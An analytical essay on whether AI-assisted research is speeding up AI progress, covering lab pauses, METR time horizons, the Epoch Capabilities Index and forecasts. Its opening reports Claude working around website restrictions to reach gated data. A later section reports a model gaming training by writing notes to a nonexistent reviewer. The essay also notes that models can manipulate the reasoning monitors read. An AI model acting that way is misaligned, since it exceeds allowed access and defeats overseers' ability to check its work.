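On October 9, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed less serious cases. For example, Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal, but it cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). The cutoff probably does little to slow AI research, since many experiments don't need the internet and web search helped agents only slightly in MLS-Bench. But researchers could find it harder to learn how agents behave on real websites.

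Outside pressure on the companies also grew. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that the disclosure prompted the White House to direct AI firms to secure their systems. The Los Angeles Times reports that California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. It is too early to know whether the lawsuit will change how OpenAI does research.

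Later that month, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. In response, OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back.

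Delaying a model's release doesn't necessarily slow research, because the company can keep using the model to develop the next one. It would lose sales and customer feedback but have more chips free for its own work. But research could slow considerably if the company decided the model was too dangerous even for its own researchers to use.

### A growing brake, or a change of route?

These events could mean that harmful mistakes will slow research more and more. OpenAI's second pause came less than two months after its first and seems to have lasted longer. Some of the new safeguards are also permanent. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the model activity it watches. On a fixed compute budget, this would leave about 83% for the activity itself, although the amount of monitoring compute varies widely and much of OpenAI's compute goes to other things.

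Like a constant failure rate, a constant delay would not stop progress from accelerating, but a delay that grows with every new model could. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects something similar, predicting that progress will increasingly "be bottlenecked by confidence in monitoring" (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). Companies check their agents partly by reading the reasoning that the models write as they work. But advanced models can manipulate this text, and they can do some complex tasks without writing any.

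The other reading is that companies will work around each new restriction by reassigning chips and staff, and continue their research. The August compute figures, that month's record number of experiments per experimenter, and Astra's release in early September, about a month after OpenAI restricted the model, all support this reading. Axios wrote in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that both companies were taking precautions but "neither is stopping." Cotra notes that in early November, Anthropic said in a filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which requires progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to the research.

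So far the second reading fits the evidence better, at least for research as a whole. Even if OpenAI's two pauses had stopped all of its research for six weeks, which they did not, the company would still have averaged about 1.8 times its old pace over the year if it had worked at twice that pace the rest of the time. It would have had to stop all research for half the year to cancel the doubling.

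But we can't infer much about future pauses from this evidence. The compute figures cover one week and one kind of work at one company, and OpenAI has published no similar breakdown for the pause that began in September. The figures also leave out people's time. In the spring, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers temporarily left their usual training work to help with safeguards. We also don't know what the delayed training runs would have produced. If a run is needed to build the model that does the next round of research, a few weeks' delay could hold up all later research, even while the chips stay busy.

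OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, which could keep the cost of safeguards from growing faster than its other research costs. Safeguards would then slow research less, provided the company could trust the models doing the work.

### Slowdowns that companies choose

In July, OpenAI could have continued training but decided to wait until its safeguards were better. Managers can reverse a decision like this and let the work resume. They couldn't do that if research slowed because the easy improvements had run out and the remaining problems were too hard for agents and researchers.

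A company that cared only about making a better model probably would not have needed the July pause. It would more likely have needed Anthropic's February interruption, because a model that learns to please a grader instead of doing the task is a worse product as well as a safety risk. The model had learned to game its training, for example by writing notes to a "reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, so Anthropic went back to a version from before the habit appeared.

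The April freeze had both kinds of cause. Anthropic was making training environments faster than its staff could check them. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for faults such as broken tasks and opportunities to cheat. Fixing these faults probably improved later training, so the month was not entirely lost.

A company that chooses to pause could lose customers to a competitor with a more capable model, Nolan notes. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier," asking the US government to help build a way to slow development if necessary. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, argued for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of each company deciding for itself. In September, President Donald Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes," Condon reports.

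Companies may choose to slow down because a hard research problem remains unsolved. According to Kahn, Pachocki warned that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. If those problems remain unsolved as models grow more capable, companies that insist on safety will have to slow down even if their agents are excellent researchers. Companies that accept more risk could keep going unless governments stop them.

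## Has AI progress sped up or slowed down so far?

OpenAI and Anthropic kept releasing stronger models despite their pauses. In 2026, two widely used measures of AI progress, METR's time horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index, rose faster than their earlier trends. Both measure the models that research produces, not the research itself, and each leaves out much of what the models can and can't do.

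### Time horizons

A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. They found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

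Earlier doubling times were longer. The first three rows below use figures from Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), and the last uses METR's new estimate.

| Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run average, as of 2025 | 210 days | 3.3-fold |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9-fold |
| January–August 2025 | 135 days | 6.5-fold |
| November 2026 update | about 110 days | 10-fold |

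The direction is clearer than the exact rates. Going from one hour to 27 hours in 20 months means doubling every 4.2 months rather than every 3.6. METR also had to change its tasks during that period because most of the original ones took people eight hours or less, according to its February progress report (METR, 2026).

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) shows how uncertain horizon estimates became once those tasks were too easy for the best models. In January, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. METR then estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and by early March Cotra thought the prediction was much too low. But the 95% range for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours. November's figure of 27 hours is close to the original prediction, though it was measured on different tasks.

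Longer tasks also take more work to prepare. Timing two specialists on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours, so testers often estimate how long a person would need. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, models now usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks, which leaves less room to measure further gains.

The tasks that remain difficult are often hard to score. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found improvement on hard-to-score tasks too, but a 27-hour horizon on checkable tasks is weak evidence of how long a model can work well on a problem that requires judgment.

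Horizons seem to be much shorter in everyday work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to estimate the task length at which their agents succeed 80% of the time. The figures imply about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam compares these with a projection of 26.7 hours for the best models, which is well over 100 times as long.

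That comparison exaggerates the gap, because METR's 27-hour horizon is for a 50% success rate. By Hamilton's formula, the comparable horizon for 80% would be about four hours. This is still roughly 20 times as long as the horizon Naam found at OpenAI, so benchmarks greatly overstate how reliable agents are at work.

Naam also argues that horizons in real work are growing much more slowly than the forecasts predicted. But by the same formula, the success rates OpenAI published for March and October imply that its agents' 50% horizon roughly tripled in those seven months, from under an hour to between two and a half and three hours. It doubled about every four and a half months, not much slower than on METR's tasks. Naam looked at a shorter period, June to October, and both results could change if researchers changed the kinds of task they delegate.

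### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number. Epoch AI set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. New tests can replace ones that models have mastered, so the index can measure progress for longer than any single test.

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. On November 11, its *Epoch Brief* reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, five points more than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released about two months earlier. At 14 points a year, two months would add about 2.3 points. One score is weak evidence, since the error range for a single model often spans several points. But GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the record the same month, which makes a fluke less likely.

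The index had sped up once before. Epoch AI estimates that the best score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. The size of the change depends heavily on the dates one compares. In the 13 months from the release of GPT-4 to April 2024, the best score rose by only 1.5 points, from 125.8 to 127.3. In the next 12 months it rose by 19.5 points. Epoch AI's estimate is much lower because it compares about two years on each side of April 2024, and the earlier period includes the large jump to GPT-4.

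Some of the apparent speedup may come from the choice of tests. Epoch AI checked four measures of AI capability in the spring of 2026. Three showed a speedup, and all three consisted mainly of programming and mathematics. Software can check answers in these fields, which makes it easier to train models on them. The fourth measure showed no speedup, although it had only about a year of data from before the change.

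A rise from 169 to 174 on the index also may not be the same amount of progress as a rise from 130 to 135, because the spacing depends on the tests and on the statistical model that combines them. The ECI and METR's horizons both rely heavily on checkable tasks, so a distortion could affect both in the same way, which makes their agreement weaker confirmation than it seems.

Companies also track pretraining loss, a model's error in predicting text after the main stage of training. Measuring it doesn't require anyone to write test questions. In November 2026, Pachocki published OpenAI's record back to GPT-3.5, and Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Loss has fallen over time at both companies. But this measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn much of their skill at coding and science, so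 a company could make rapid progress in that stage without any change in its loss curve.

### More chips, better methods, or AI researchers?

Faster AI progress does not by itself show that AI is speeding up research. The 2024 speedup roughly coincided with the first reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Coding agents did little of the research at the time, so people were probably responsible for most of the speedup.

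More compute is another possible cause of faster progress, but its growth has slowed. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) tracks the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter. That quarterly total grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and about 2.5-fold a year after that. If progress depended only on the supply of new chips, we would expect it to have slowed too.

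The supply of chips is only a rough guide to what a company can do with them. Epoch AI estimates that the world's total capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, largely because newer chips are much better at this work. A fast-growing company can also buy a larger share of the supply.

Better methods seem to have contributed more to AI progress than larger training runs. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were among the most capable in the world. Outside estimates of their training compute have usually been too high. Many analysts estimate algorithmic progress by subtracting the effect of compute from the total gain, so if they overestimated the compute,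 they probably underestimated the contribution of better methods.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that better methods made training about six times as efficient each year. If a company's training compute also grew 2.5-fold a year, in line with chip sales, the combined effect after one year would be the same as using 15 times as much compute with the old methods. Measured in doublings, better methods would account for about two-thirds of that growth.

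But compute also helps researchers find better methods. Kaplan still calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because experiments require it. So the training runs for released models can be small even while the research budget is large and growing.

Money for that budget has been growing quickly. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing eightfold a year. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, so more chips and staff could explain part of any speedup at the company.

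METR tried to separate these causes in its assessment of Anthropic. It estimated that the pace of progress had about doubled and guessed that AI was responsible for "perhaps ≈80%" of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues base their forecasts on a 1.7-fold speedup from AI, which they derived from this estimate. We can approximate their figure by treating 80% of a doubling as a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.74, which leaves a factor of about 1.15 for the other causes.

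METR would not have been surprised by a total speedup from 1.3 to 3. If the 80% is right, AI's part would range from about 1.2 to 2.4. But the 80% is also a guess, so the true range is wider.

The speedup METR estimates is more impressive because the pace Anthropic roughly doubled was already fast by historical standards. According to Mowshowitz, the comparison period ran from March 2024 to October 2025, when the ECI was already rising much faster than before.

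Outsiders can see only part of this change. Mowshowitz notes that the scores of Anthropic's public models could also fit a one-time jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change in the trend. Including models that Anthropic had not released makes continued acceleration look more likely, and raised one estimate of the speedup from about 1.7 to 1.9.

METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question. METR's estimate is still the best available, because nobody else has published an outside assessment based on comparable access to a company's internal data.

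### Why activity is not progress

OpenAI has published more about its research activity than Anthropic has. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research staff ran 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. At that time, the median researcher by agent use used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000.

By October the median had reached $2,400, about four times its level roughly two months earlier. If AI use were a good measure of progress, OpenAI's research would have become about four times as productive in that time. No available measure of its models or its agents' success suggests a change that large.

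OpenAI's November report divides its measures into inputs, process and outputs. Inputs include the use of agents, the cost of that use relative to human labor, and how researchers spend their time. For the research process, the company tracks activity and asks researchers for their views. The outputs are lines of code changed, research experiments, and the company's own version of the ECI.

Only the last of these measures how capable the models are. Code and experiments are the daily work that goes into building a better model. August's record number of experiments per experimenter is hard to interpret because an experiment counts the same whether it reveals a new method or, like most of GPT-5.5's attempts at the speedrun, only recombines the same few settings.

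Counts of code have the same weakness. Anthropic says the eightfold rise in the code its typical engineer merges almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity, not quality. Agents may write longer programs than people would for the same purpose.

The increase could still reflect a real gain. METR researcher Kwa (2026) assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, then applied several standard economic models. In every model, coding agents alone more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

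Doubling researchers' output would not double the pace of progress, because research also needs compute. With Ho and Whitfill's weight of two-thirds on compute, researchers would have to become eight times as productive to double total research effort (8^(1/3) = 2), which is within Cotra's range of four to nine times. So Kwa's result, if correct, would be evidence that progress has sped up noticeably, but probably not that its pace has doubled.

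Asking researchers how much faster they work doesn't avoid the problem. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a survey of model use that Anthropic relied on in its February risk report. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions. Earlier METR research also found that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately.

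Some signs of activity are more closely tied to a bottleneck. OpenAI reports that fewer researchers now ask for help in one of its main technical support channels, apparently because agents solve their problems. Attendance also fell at sessions where several teams helped colleagues with experiments, and one team stopped holding them so it could work on other improvements. This is evidence that agents have removed a delay, but it doesn't show how much faster the models improved as a result.

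*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends using several measures together, because no single one tracks automation or its effects perfectly. For example, benchmarks may show what agents could do, while records of researchers' time show whether people rely on them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers the share of research that AI performs, human oversight of agents, and the allocation of compute. An increase in AI's share of research would show that research is becoming more automated, but the pace could stay the same if agents merely replaced people.

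### What the forecasters expect

The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts sharply in the autumn. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their expectations had barely moved. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave even odds that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team in the world without AI. In November, everyone who wrote the project's new update thought it would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. Their largest single reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic.

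They used several methods, most of which extend a recent trend:

| What the method extends | Expected arrival |
|---|---|
| Recent growth in AI's research judgment, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| The gain in research speed from each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| The level of automation of Anthropic's research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
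| The project's full model, fitted to a 1.7-fold speedup in November | February 2027 |

Only the full model in this table includes the effect of further automation on the pace of research. The other four mostly depend on recent trends continuing, so a return to the pace of people working alone would refute them, but an end to the acceleration would not. The argument for a slowdown directly challenges these forecasts because it implies that trends will weaken as agents reach harder problems.

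The methods agree fairly well but are not independent. Several depend on data from Anthropic, and more than one would give dates that are too early if METR overestimated the speedup. The full model is also sensitive to how quickly the speedup grew. When Lifland and colleagues added an estimate that AI had sped up progress 1.2-fold in May, the predicted arrival moved later.

Ege Erdil expects a much longer wait, with a median date of 2040 for full automation. If compute limits research as much as Erdil thinks, research can speed up now and still reach that limit well before AI replaces people everywhere. But Erdil also gives a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029.

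The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives even later dates. Its panel forecast when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens by 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The panel answered in April and May, before the autumn's mathematical discoveries and METR's assessment.

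The later dates partly reflect a harder target, since an AI could do all of a company's machine-learning research and still be worse than good lawyers or managers at their jobs. But this probably doesn't explain the whole gap. If the best ECI score kept rising by 14 points a year until 2047, it would gain almost 300 points, about 15 times the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Anyone who expects to wait that long must think the trend will slow, or that higher benchmark scores will improve AI's ability to do real work surprisingly little.

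Forecasters have erred in both directions. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared events with *AI 2027*, a scenario their group published in 2025. They estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised the estimate to about 75%. By November, however, the group judged that the speedup from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. Greenblatt, by contrast, had expected AI to speed up progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz.

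### Which slowdowns the record contradicts

The evidence most clearly contradicts the claim that AI progress is slower now than before agents began helping. Time horizons and ECI scores are both rising faster than they did before 2024, and even the lowest estimate of Anthropic's recent speedup is a factor of 1.1. Progress could have slowed only if several measures were seriously wrong at once.

Progress also shows no sign of having returned to the human pace after a brief burst. That would require the gains from AI to have largely disappeared, but METR thinks they were still large in October. This evidence is weaker, because 1.1 is close to 1 and no outsider has made a similar assessment of OpenAI or Google. An early plateau at one company might also not show up in public scores if others were still improving.

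The remaining meaning of "slowing down" is progress that is slower than forecast, and here the record is mixed. Progress was at first slower than *AI 2027* predicted, but then it was faster than the same group's August forecasts.

A continued rise cannot rule out a later limit, even a fairly close one. Suppose that time horizons double every 3.6 months at first but can never exceed 2,000 hours, about one working year. In the simplest model of growth toward a ceiling, the growth rate at horizon *x* is:

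growth rate = *g* · (1 − *x*/2,000)

Here *g* is the growth rate without a ceiling. At 27 hours, growth is only 1.4% slower than *g*, so the doubling time is 3.65 months instead of 3.6. No existing measurement could detect that difference. After another 11 months, the horizon would reach 200 hours and the doubling time would be 4.0 months, still a small change for such a noisy measure. The doubling time would not reach 7.2 months until the horizon hit 1,000 hours, almost two years after the 27-hour point.

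Nobody knows whether AI progress has a ceiling. A limit on open-ended research could be especially hard to see coming, because people still make most of the high-level decisions and the main measures of progress consist largely of tasks with checkable results. Scores on those tasks could keep rising after AI agents had stopped getting better at choosing what to study.

Progress might also slow because compute or research staff grows more slowly, as Lifland and Kokotajlo expected in February before allowing for automation. The ECI would show that slowdown too, but we could not tell from the score alone whether it was caused by a shortage of chips and people or by the agents' failures.
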